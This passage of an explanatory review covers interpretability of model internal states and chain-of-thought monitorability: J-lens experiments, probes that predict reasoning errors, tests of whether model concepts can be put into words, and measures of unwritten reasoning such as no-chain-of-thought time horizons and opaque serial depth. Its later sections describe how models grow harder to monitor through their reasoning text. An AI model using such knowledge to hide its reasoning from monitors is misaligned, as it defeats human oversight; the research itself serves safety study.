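Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to study which internal states a model can report and reason with. Each token has a J-lens direction, and only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at any moment. The J-space is their name for the set of states that such small combinations can form. They compare it to the "global workspace" proposed in neuroscience, where a small selection of the brain's contents is available to many processes at once.

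Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens output just before the model answered. When the researchers replaced the internal state's component along the "soccer" direction with an equal one along the "rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

This could work even if the J-space had no special role, so they also measured whole concepts without the lens. They asked the model to talk about a concept, recorded its state, and subtracted the average state for other concepts. The J-space held only 6 to 7% of a typical concept's variance. When they swapped this part, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, rescaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

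The researchers found a similar pattern in reasoning that the model does not write out. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider without writing the word. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the model's internal state changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 problems of this kind, swapping the J-space part of the unwritten step's representation changed the answer accordingly in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest of the representation did so in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers held the J-space fixed.

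The model sometimes uses information without going through the J-space. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while it read a question. The model then said that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish.

Suppressing the most active J-space directions reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but barely affected multiple-choice questions or sentiment judgements. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The written steps seem to hold some of the intermediate results, which fits the argument that long calculations have to pass through text.

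The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the model's states. Features outside it were mostly low-level ones, such as syntax and bookkeeping. Some of the information outside it can still be put into words, and can enter the J-space when a task requires it. While continuing a text with regular line breaks, the model kept track of line length, but no numbers were visible in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length, the model used the same information to answer "46", and numbers appeared in the lens.

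The experiments also don't show that everything a model reasons with has a name. The lens can only be used to search for a given token, so the researchers chose steps that have one, such as "spider" and "China". Swaps worked less well for number words, perhaps because the model's working representation of a number doesn't match the token. In some layers, the dictionary features closest to the J-space had stronger effects on later processing than the single-token directions did. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the lens only partly captures the real workspace.

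Dehaene and Naccache's invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), describes close parallels with global workspace theory, which they helped develop. It also discusses the limits of the comparison and proposes further tests. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model.

### Signs of failure before the text shows them

Probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal states, can sometimes predict whether a chain of thought will succeed before the model writes it. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The researchers recorded the state in every layer after the model had read a problem and before it wrote anything, then trained a probe to predict whether the eventual answer would be right. They repeated this after each tenth of the chain of thought, and concluded that the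 states carry information about success before the reasoning is complete.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe that used only the model's internal state at the first step of reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.787, 98% of its score with the whole chain. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a smaller reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, the first-step AUROC was 0.686.

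The researchers also trained a classifier on the words of the first step to estimate how well a reader could predict errors from the text. If the internal state predicts them better, that is meant to show that it contains information the text lacks. But the classifier considers only how often words occur, so it could easily miss a wrong sign in an equation that a mathematician would notice. The comparison may therefore overstate how much information the text lacks. The paper's title calls the signal diagnostic, not causal, because it predicts errors but there is no evidence that the model uses it to produce or avoid them.

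A simpler explanation for much early prediction is that a state may reveal that the question is hard, and hard questions produce more failures. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this in models that pass their states through the same layers several times. Internal states added little to predictions across different questions once the analysis accounted for question difficulty, solution length and the model's confidence in its tokens. They still helped to tell right answers from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

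*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports a causal test in which researchers took states from a model while it reasoned in text and inserted them, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. On average, 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B were enough to recover the answer. Some states therefore carry a result, or a way to reach it, in a form the model can use without the written steps.

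Decoders have found more specific content. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decoded its states and found references to Russian even before the word "vodka" in the user's message. The descriptions suggested the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

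None of this content is hard to put into words. "I will probably get this wrong" and "this user's first language is Russian" are plain English sentences. These experiments show that models leave information out of their text, but not that they are unable to express it.

### Why an English description cannot settle the question

A decoder trained to write English will describe any internal state in English, even one that English expresses poorly. It might then describe the nearest ordinary concept instead, and that description would read as smoothly as a correct one.

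The reconstruction score of a natural language autoencoder measures how much of an internal state can be recovered from a text description of it. With scores of 0.6 to 0.8, between 20 and 40% of the variance is lost. Some of that could be content that English can't express. But the descriptions have a length limit, and the scores were still rising slowly with further training, so some of the loss may be avoidable. The lost part may also be bookkeeping that nobody would want to read. In the J-space experiments, less than a tenth of a concept's variance produced most of its effect, so the amount of variance lost doesn't show how much the loss matters.

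A high score would not prove that English is adequate either, because training could produce a private code between the two copies. In some early runs, where the researchers had not first trained the system on readable summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. To test the finished systems for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the descriptions conveyed most of their information through their ordinary meaning. This is fairly good evidence against a gap that affects most of a model's states, but the lost part could still include the concept behind a particular hard sentence.

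### Comparing a hard passage with an easy one

The easiest way to check the thought behind "marinade path unaffected" doesn't require a decoder. The researchers restart the model many times from just before the phrase. If it sometimes writes "the slower backup route still works" instead, and someone who knows the program confirms that the two mean the same thing, then the same thought almost certainly lay behind both. The model was in the same internal state at each restart, and only the random draw of tokens decided which wording it used.

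If the model never writes the phrase plainly from that point, the researchers look for an easy-to-read passage elsewhere where it discusses the same route. They decode the states at about ten positions before each phrase, using a lens and a sentence decoder. They leave out the phrase itself because a decoder could just repeat the word "marinade". They run the decoder several times and keep the claims that recur. They also give a separate model only the text up to that point and ask what comes next. If it guesses "a slow backup route" as often as the decoder reports it, the decoder may only be inferring this from the text.

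Next, researchers write the candidate concept in plain words and alter the state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". In a description of the model's state, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt a state from each version of the description and added the difference to the model's actual state. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, so a failed edit is weak evidence unless the same tool has worked on a similar passage.

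The easy passage provides that check. For both passages, the researchers change "slow backup route" to "fast main route" in the description and add the resulting difference to the state. They also make a second change that doesn't depend on any description. They average the states that come before uses of "marinade" and subtract the average for other passages, which gives a direction. They take out the part of this direction that lines up with the token "marinade", because removing that part from the state would suppress the word whatever it meant. They then remove the rest of the direction from the state. Random changes of the same size serve as a control.

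The table gives invented results for 100 continuations in each condition. It shows the percentage that still contain "marinade" for the hard passage and the percentage that still mention the backup route for the easy passage.

| Passage and change | Ordinary concept, odd word | Word used from habit | Description misses something | Editing tool fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, no change | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
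| Hard, random change | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Hard, measured direction removed | 30 | 75 | 30 | 30 |
| Hard, description edited | 33 | 76 | 74 | 74 |
| Easy, no change | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Easy, random change | 86 | 86 | 86 | 86 |
| Easy, description edited | 35 | 35 | 35 | 84 |

With 100 continuations, differences of five or six points could easily be chance. In the first column, the same plain description controls both the odd word and the ordinary one, so the cause is poor writing: "marinade" is a bad name for a backup route. In the second column, no edit specific to the concept changes the word, which suggests a leftover habit. The last column is uninformative because the edit doesn't work even on the easy passage.

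Only the third column is consistent with a representation gap. In that column, something in the state produces the word and the editing tool works on the easy passage, but the plain description still fails to capture what matters. A better description might succeed, so several people who know the program should each write one. The researchers should also check whether the measured direction changes the model's decisions, such as which bug it fixes next, because a direction that affects only word choice may be only a stylistic habit.

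None of the published case studies makes this comparison between a hard-to-follow passage and an easy one on the same subject. The rabbit couplet in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper was easy to read. The paper's other cases, like those of Gurnee and colleagues, start from something a model left unsaid or did unexpectedly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and finished systems for several popular open models, so outside researchers could run the comparison on a model whose reasoning text they can read.

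## Testing whether a model's concept can be put into words

Suppose several informed people describe what "marinade" seems to stand for, but editing the model's state based on their descriptions never changes the word it writes. The concept might just lack a name, or it might be one that no description can convey. These possibilities call for different remedies, and telling them apart requires testing readers as well as the model.

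### Three kinds of concept

Some concepts have a common word or phrase. If "marinade path" means "backup route", the model should have written "backup route", and there is no representation gap.

Other concepts have no word but can be explained in a paragraph. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of the Korean word "jeong", an affection that develops only over time, through shared experience, and can mix love with hate. English speakers can understand that explanation, so the remedy is to define a new word once and then use it.

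Some concepts may be impossible to explain adequately at any practical length. Reading about how to balance on a bicycle, for example, isn't enough to let someone ride one. A new word helps less with such concepts because, as Hewitt and colleagues accept, people can refer to a concept without understanding it. To understand it, they would need examples or practice.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

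The chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero provide some of the best evidence about unfamiliar machine concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) explains how the researchers found and taught these concepts.

They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve ideas that the program had learned late in training. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations, so the researchers could compare its internal states along the continuation it preferred with its states along worse ones. They looked for a direction v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

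v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t. Here z⁺ₜ is the state in the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ the state in a worse one. Such a direction stands for something the preferred line has more of, such as active pieces. Reversing the inequality finds things that the preferred line avoids, such as losing a piece.

Many of these directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and compared its progress with that of a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

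To measure novelty, the researchers recorded AlphaZero's internal states on 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games. They tried to rebuild each concept's direction from each set, and kept the concept only if the error was consistently smaller with AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter, so fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both.

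Four leading grandmasters then took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues published the scores without names, as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

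| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the players improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Chance would produce a gain this large only a few times in a hundred if all the answers were independent, but they came from four people and a small number of concepts, and the fourth player improved by one puzzle. No comparison group practised on ordinary puzzles, so some of the gain could reflect practice or an easier final set. But players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, so the scores may understate what they learned.

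One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing, then retreated the bishop to its intended square. The pawn's advance exposed the enemy king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to that square, but after seeing AlphaZero's line wrote a clear explanation of why provoking the pawn was clever. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept beforehand and two of four afterwards.

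People could explain individual moves in words. The general concept is harder to state usefully, because "improve your pieces and restrict your opponent's" describes a lot of good chess and would not tell a player which move to choose. A better explanation might, but the study did not test one, since all the grandmasters learned from puzzles. If a second group did as well after reading a page of text, that would show that the concept can be put into words and had only lacked a name.

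A grandmaster did not seem to learn another concept, which put space and activity ahead of material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in another puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that this concept may be inherently difficult or need more examples. The concept may be hard to explain, but four puzzles are too few to tell. The study also can't show how common such concepts are, because the researchers kept only those they had managed to teach to another network.

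### Words that a model learns and then defines

Researchers can ask a language model for an explanation directly. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught invented words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and then asked it what the words meant.

Each invented word was a new token with its own embedding. To teach a word for very short answers, the researchers added "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank, to ordinary questions and paired each question with a one-sentence reply. They then looked for the embedding e that gave the lowest average value of

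L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

where x is the question with the new word in it, y⁺ is a reply that shows the concept and y⁻ is the model's usual reply. L is low when the model makes y⁺ more likely, both in itself and relative to y⁻. Training changed only e, and the rest of the model stayed fixed. The embedding started as a copy of an unrelated word's, such as "accurate", and the model never saw a definition. Each word had 2,100 training examples.

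The researchers measured how far a word moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples:

score = (result − usual) / (target − usual)

Gemma's replies normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the one-sentence training replies averaged 1.2. A word that brought the average down to 22 would score about 50%. Across seven concepts, including flattery, refusal and wrong answers, the invented words scored 92% on average.

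They then asked Gemma for synonyms of each word and asked it twelve open questions about the word's meaning. A larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the answers to the questions into one instruction. To check these descriptions, the researchers put them in the prompt in place of the invented word and measured the behaviour again. The condensed instructions averaged 83%, nearly as much as the invented words, compared with only 25% for the first synonym.

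Some synonyms looked wrong to people but still worked. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. In an early experiment, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for its word for one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, a score of about 65%. One such request, for a tiramisu recipe, produced "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, where the median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. "Unrivaled" made Gemma's answers more flattering and "tiny" made them wrong more often, though both effects were much weaker.

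Hewitt's account of the work, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* (Columbia University), adds that "lack" captured the invented word's terse tone better than an explicit request for a single sentence did. Still, "answer in as few words as possible, without full sentences" seems to describe that tone fairly well. So an odd word can have a definite effect on a model and still have a plain equivalent. This could be true of o3's "vantage", but o3 picked up its vocabulary during reasoning training, while researchers deliberately taught Gemma the word that led to "lack".

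A model can also fail to describe something very simple. One invented word made Gemma use the word "like" far more often, and scored 103%. Gemma's description of the invented word scored only 32%, although "use the word 'like' a lot" would have been enough. A model's failure to define its own term is therefore weak evidence that the term cannot be defined. According to Columbia University's account, researchers do not yet know when this kind of self-description works.

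Hewitt and colleagues also tested a concept with no everyday name: replies to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to its own standard reply. The invented word produced such replies 67% of the time, compared with 28% for a prompt with five examples instead, which suggests that examples convey this concept poorly.

But the invented word for "short", which they trained alongside it, produced such replies 72% of the time, so an ordinary idea accounted for much, but not all, of the unfamiliar one. When the researchers asked for replies that were both probable and full of numbers, 24% were probable, compared with 11% using examples, and very few were short.

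In these experiments, the model could read an invented word but not write it, and it learned the words for the seven simple concepts mostly from one form of request. A word that works only in "Give me a ___ answer" may be more like a switch than a word. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains the model to write the new word and uses several kinds of question.

### A test of definition and use

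Researchers can use the same approach to test the odd terms in a hard passage. They ask for a definition of each term, give the definition to a reader who has not seen the passage, and check whether that reader can use the term correctly.

Tests of a model's concept have to measure use, because a model that can define a concept well may still be unable to use it. *CNeo-Bench* (2026), a test built on 4,759 new Chinese expressions, found that models could describe some of them correctly but not use them. One model explained that an odd spelling was 行吧 ("okay") with its characters split into parts, but gave a paraphrase when asked to restore the original. *Concept Tokens* (2026), which trains a new token from a definition, also tests both description and use. It checks whether the model can summarise the concept, use it in unrelated tasks such as telling a joke, and draw analogies with it.

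Suppose a model that plans delivery routes reports, "Most of Tuesday's late drops were handoff-shadow stops." The researchers return to the end of the session, where the model still has all its context, and ask for a definition of at most 40 words. It replies, "A handoff-shadow stop is a delivery that was late only because the previous driver handed over the van late. The new driver lost no more time."

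Next, the researchers need to know how the model uses the term. They restart it many times from the same point and ask whether each of 60 new deliveries is a handoff-shadow stop. They leave out the definition because the model might otherwise apply it, even if it had been using the term differently. They keep the 40 deliveries on which nearly all the runs agree. If the runs disagreed about most deliveries, the term would have no stable meaning for a definition to capture, and drift would be a better explanation than a representation gap.

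Different groups of readers then judge the 40 deliveries, half of which are handoff-shadow stops. One group gets only the original term, and a second gets the plain phrase "late because of a late handover". A third gets the full definition, and a fourth gets 20 other deliveries that the model has already labelled.

Suppose readers given only the term get 57% right, barely better than guessing, while those given the plain phrase get 90% and those given the definition get 92%. Then the concept has an ordinary expression, and the model wrote poorly by not using it. If readers given the plain phrase instead get 60%, while those given the definition still get 92%, the concept lacks a short ordinary name, and the model should have defined its term.

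If readers given the definition also scored only 60%, but those given the labelled examples scored 88%, people might learn the concept better from examples than from explanations. Before anyone concludes that, several other people who know the work should try to write a better definition, since Gemma's trouble with "like" shows how badly a model can describe an easy concept. If no group did well, the concept might be too hard for these readers, or 20 examples might be too few.

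### How a false definition can pass

Suppose the model had instead defined a handoff-shadow stop as "a late delivery in the first hour after a change of driver". This definition is wrong, but it is clear and plausible, so readers would say that it makes sense and could repeat it in their own words. They could also apply it correctly to typical cases, as the first two rows of the table show.

| Late delivery | How the model uses the term | False definition |
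|---|---|---|
| Half an hour after a late handover, with no other delay | Yes | Yes |
| In mid-shift after a punctual handover, because of a closed road | No | No |
| Half an hour after a punctual handover, because of a flat tyre | No | Yes |
| Three hours after a late handover, with no other delay | Yes | No |

If all 40 deliveries were like those in the first two rows, readers who followed the false definition would get every one right. With ten deliveries of each type, they would get half right, no better than guessing. So someone has to read the definition, think of slightly different rules that would also fit the typical cases, and add deliveries for which those rules and the definition give different answers. The labels still come from the model's own use of the term.

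In a similar case, Hewitt and colleagues trained one invented word on incorrect answers. The description drawn from the twelve questions was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters, or to break off. This is a poor description of a merely incorrect answer, yet it scored 127%, higher than the invented word's 103%, because the grader rated only how well each reply fitted the idea of a wrong answer, and gibberish fits it very well. A second score for whether the reply was a coherent attempt at the question would probably have revealed the difference.

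Testing a definition on a fresh model costs less than testing it on a person, but it can make the definition look better or worse than it is. "Lack" worked on Gemini as well as Gemma, so a model might do well with a definition that baffles people. A model can also do badly with a good definition. *KoAGE* (2026), which tested models on new Korean words, found that a model can keep its existing analysis of a familiar-looking word even when the prompt includes the correct definition.

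A model might therefore keep associating "shadow" with following another van. Researchers can check for this by repeating the test with a meaningless label, such as "a zeb stop", in place of the original term. To test whether people can understand the concept, they also need at least some human readers.

### Whether a description must lose information

The test assumes that a description can be good enough, but there is a general reason to doubt this. *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (Mickens, 2026) argues that models compute with vectors, and that translating between vectors and language loses information in both directions. A model's words, and the words that researchers extract from its internal states, might therefore always misrepresent its computation. Mickens concludes that safeguards that depend on reading those words can never be completely sound.

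Mickens uses the term "linguistic illegibility" for any words that fail to represent how the model works, even if they are easy to read. The term is closer in meaning to unfaithfulness than to the difficulty of reading a phrase like "marinade path unaffected".

The claim that a model loses information when it reads text is doubtful. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different texts generally lead to different internal states in a transformer, so the text it reads is not lost.

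Each token the model outputs carries far less information than the vector behind it. A computer with the model's weights and the full text so far can recover the model's internal states by running the model again, apart from small rounding differences. But a person reading the text cannot do this calculation.

Some information loss is unavoidable for such a reader. A 30-token description can carry at most about 500 bits, while Kuratov and colleagues packed about 4,900 bits into a single vector. If a model's states vary anywhere near that much, many different states must share the same description.

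Sharing a description is harmless if the states do not differ in any way the reader cares about. Let d(h) be the description of a state h, and q(h) the correct answer to the reader's question about it. The description is adequate for that question if

d(h₁) = d(h₂) implies q(h₁) = q(h₂)

for any two states h₁ and h₂. In the delivery example, "late because of a late handover" could describe thousands of states that differ in the street, the weather and the driver's name. If a manager wants to know whether the new driver caused the delay, the answer is no in all of them. If the manager wants to know who handed the van over late, the description fails, and adding a name repairs it.

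Familiar file formats also lose information and still serve their purpose. Princeton University's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* gives the examples of MP3, which discards sounds people cannot hear, and JPEG, which discards subtle variations in colour.

Mickens's conclusion about security largely holds despite this objection. Someone guarding against a dangerous model cannot list every relevant question in advance, and the discarded detail could be the one that matters. The argument is much weaker as an explanation of why prose is hard to follow, because it applies equally to a model's clearest sentences. It would explain a particular hard sentence only if the reader needed to distinguish two states that could not be distinguished by any description of reasonable length.

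## Estimating how much reasoning is never written down

In Gurnee and colleagues' leg-counting problem, the model answered "8" without writing "spider", and the answer was clear. A model that did half an hour of mathematics without writing down any steps and then wrote "The answer is 42" would be just as easy to read.

Text can be hard to follow even when the model does little unwritten reasoning. The small model that Clark and colleagues trained learned to drop "that" almost everywhere, though the sentences it was writing needed hardly any reasoning. The amount of unwritten reasoning is therefore a poor guide to style. It matters more for the representation gap, because any reasoning with a concept that has no words must happen outside the text. A model that can do a lot of unwritten reasoning could be using such concepts, but its unwritten steps may all be as ordinary as "spider". Measuring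 unwritten reasoning therefore gives a rough upper limit on reasoning with wordless concepts, but can't show that any exists.

Unwritten reasoning can still indirectly make text harder to follow, because a model that can take a large step internally may leave that step out of its explanation even when the reader needs it. Writing the step out solves the problem, so this is a case of audience mismatch.

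### Tasks that need written reasoning

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought can reveal how a model reasons. On some tasks the model has to write out its reasoning, because the problem takes more dependent steps than it can complete between one token and the next. On other tasks it could answer directly but tends to write its reasoning anyway. They expect the first reason to apply to the most severe risks, since a sophisticated cyberattack, for example, would probably take sophisticated planning.

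If a model writes out 12 × 13 in three lines, it may not have needed any of them. If it can solve a problem with forty dependent steps only when it writes out its work, it must be using some of the intermediate results it wrote down. Even then, ten lines might be enough, with the model writing down only every fourth result.

It is also easier for a model to stop writing out steps that it only tends to write than steps that it needs. Further training could teach a model to stop writing out short calculations without any change to its design. A later model may also be able to do a task without writing out the steps that an earlier model needed.

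### From accuracy to a time horizon

To find that boundary, researchers measure how often a model is right when it has to answer immediately, without a chain of thought. They turn its reasoning off and check that the reply contains only the answer. They also have to decide whether to allow dots or other filler before the answer, since some models can use the extra positions to compute.

A score of 60% means little unless one knows how hard the questions were. A time horizon expresses the result in human working time instead. Researchers record how long skilled people need for each problem, test the model on the same problems, and fit a curve such as

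p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a problem that takes a person time t, and k sets how quickly success falls as problems get longer. The horizon h is the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time. With h = 4 minutes and k = 1, the model solves 80% of one-minute problems, 50% of four-minute problems and 20% of sixteen-minute problems.

A four-minute horizon doesn't mean the model goes through four minutes of human reasoning. A person might spend three of those minutes doing arithmetic that the model does in a single pass, or looking for a theorem that the model remembers. The figure also applies only to the kind of problem tested. If the model saw the problems in training, it may not need to reason at all.

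The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated this horizon for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on mathematics. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, reports an estimate of about 30 minutes, by far the longest of any GPT model. Astra's general ability would have suggested five to nine minutes, according to the post. The institute warned that it had had little time for testing, and that test problems might have leaked into the training data and inflated the estimate.

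Contamination would have to be extensive to explain the whole jump. On the curve above, a model with a true horizon of eight minutes solves about 21% of 30-minute problems. To reach 50%, it would have to know the answers to over a third of them in advance. This estimate is rough, and a steeper or flatter curve would change it. A smaller leak could still explain part of the jump. Outside researchers can't check, because OpenAI does not offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning turned off.

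TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who similarly wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head".

### Perplexity and unwritten reasoning

In November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), which found that models perform better without a chain of thought when the base model, before any later training, has lower perplexity.

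Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Clark and colleagues used a related measure to find unusual wording in a text, whereas here the text stays the same and the score describes the model.

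There is a plausible reason for the link. During training, a base model must predict each token without writing any working first. If the text reads "37 × 24 = 888", a model that can't multiply will spread its probability over many numbers. To put more of it on "888", the model must either remember the product or calculate it in one pass. Ordinary text is full of such places because people leave out much of their working when they write. Training a model to write like people therefore also rewards it for working out the steps they left out.

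Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the study, had made the same connection two months earlier in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that as the original training improves, models become much smarter even when they don't put their reasoning into words. He gave this as one of three reasons why OpenAI can rely less on reading the chain of thought. The others are that models increasingly mix reasoning with communication and tool use, which has to be supervised, and that they are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning.

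*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) makes the most direct argument for a link between a model's perplexity and its ability to reason without writing. The post collects evidence that models with lower perplexity consistently have more of this ability, and it calls for every leading company to publish the relationship for its own models.

A correlation across models doesn't establish the cause. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer, and may have seen more mathematics. Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because perplexity depends on how text is split into tokens. Longer tokens give a higher perplexity for equally good predictions, since the same total uncertainty is spread over fewer tokens. A cleaner test would compare copies of one model saved at different points in its original training, so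 that its design stayed the same while its perplexity fell.

If perplexity is the cause, unwritten reasoning will grow with ordinary progress, even if no company tries to increase it. The OpenAI study predicts this growth. It describes both performance without a chain of thought and a model's ability to control its chain of thought on request as imperfect proxies for monitorability. It concludes that, together, these measures indicate that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning text.

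The UK institute reported a similar trend in December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected. According to UK AISI's summary for general readers, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), this finding is based on the institute's tests of models before release. The finding covers several properties at once, so it is weaker evidence about unwritten reasoning than the time horizon is.

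### Opaque serial depth

Performance without a chain of thought shows how much unwritten reasoning a trained model does, while a second measure, opaque serial depth, estimates how much its design allows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it as the length of the longest computation that passes through no interpretable step, such as a written token. Only operations that depend on one another add to the length. A thousand additions done in parallel count as one step, but two additions count as two steps if one needs the result of the other.

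To count steps, they break the calculation into operations on one or two numbers. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because two pairs can be added in parallel and then their sums added together. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit computes a sum, then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

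- In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four inputs by weights (1 step), adds the products (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four inputs by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. This is an upper bound on the depth, because another arrangement might compute the same function in fewer steps. Strictly, depth is defined by the shallowest arrangement of reasonable size. The size limit rules out a giant lookup table, which would look shallow however much reasoning had gone into its answers.

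If the second layer's output goes back through the same layer so that the layer runs three times, the depth becomes 2 + (3 × 4) + 3 = 17, but the network has no more weights than before.

The same counting works for language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the depth of Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, at no more than 4,490, and that of the 27B version at no more than 11,662. The length of the text has little effect on the depth. Doubling the length adds only eight steps in the small model.

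An automatic count of depth suggests that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, are shallower than ordinary ones. The count was 4,096 for one such model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which does a similar amount of work per token. Part of the difference comes from the number of layers, since Gemma has 48 and the other model has 28.

Redwood Research gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

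depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, D the length of the vector and T the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 32 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,624. Redwood Research allows somewhat different basic operations from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so its totals are not comparable with the Gemma figures above.

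The table applies the formula to variations on that model.

| Design | Longest unwritten path |
|---|---|
| 32 layers, with a token written after each pass | 2,624 |
| The same, with vectors twice as long | 2,752 |
| 32 layers run twice for each token | 5,248 |
| 32 layers run four times for each token | 10,496 |
| Six passes joined by vectors instead of tokens | 15,744 |
| 1,000 passes joined by vectors instead of tokens | 2,624,000 |

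Longer vectors add almost nothing to the depth of a model's unwritten reasoning, because the extra arithmetic happens in parallel. Repeating layers multiplies the depth, and replacing tokens with vectors removes any fixed limit on it. Redwood Research's survey of open models found that depth closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. None of the models that reason in written text had a depth above 17,000.

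A model's depth limits how much reasoning it can do without writing, but training determines how much of that capacity it uses. Two models of the same depth can therefore differ greatly in what they do without writing, which is why perplexity can matter even when a model's design stays the same.

The measure also doesn't account for how odd the text is. Redwood Research counts a token as interpretable if the model first learned it from human text, even if later training has made the chain of thought illegible. A line full of "vantage" and "illusions" would still count as a written step. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scores as unusually deep because of long chains of operations that accomplish very little, which Redwood Research considers a flaw in its own definition.

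### Recurrent depth and GPT-6 Astra

A looped transformer runs the same layers more than once for each token, a technique also called recurrent depth. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, describes two open examples. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, for a total of 44 layer passes per token, and Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for a total of 192. Looping saves memory because the model stores fewer weights, but it takes about as much computation as a model with 44 or 192 separate layers.

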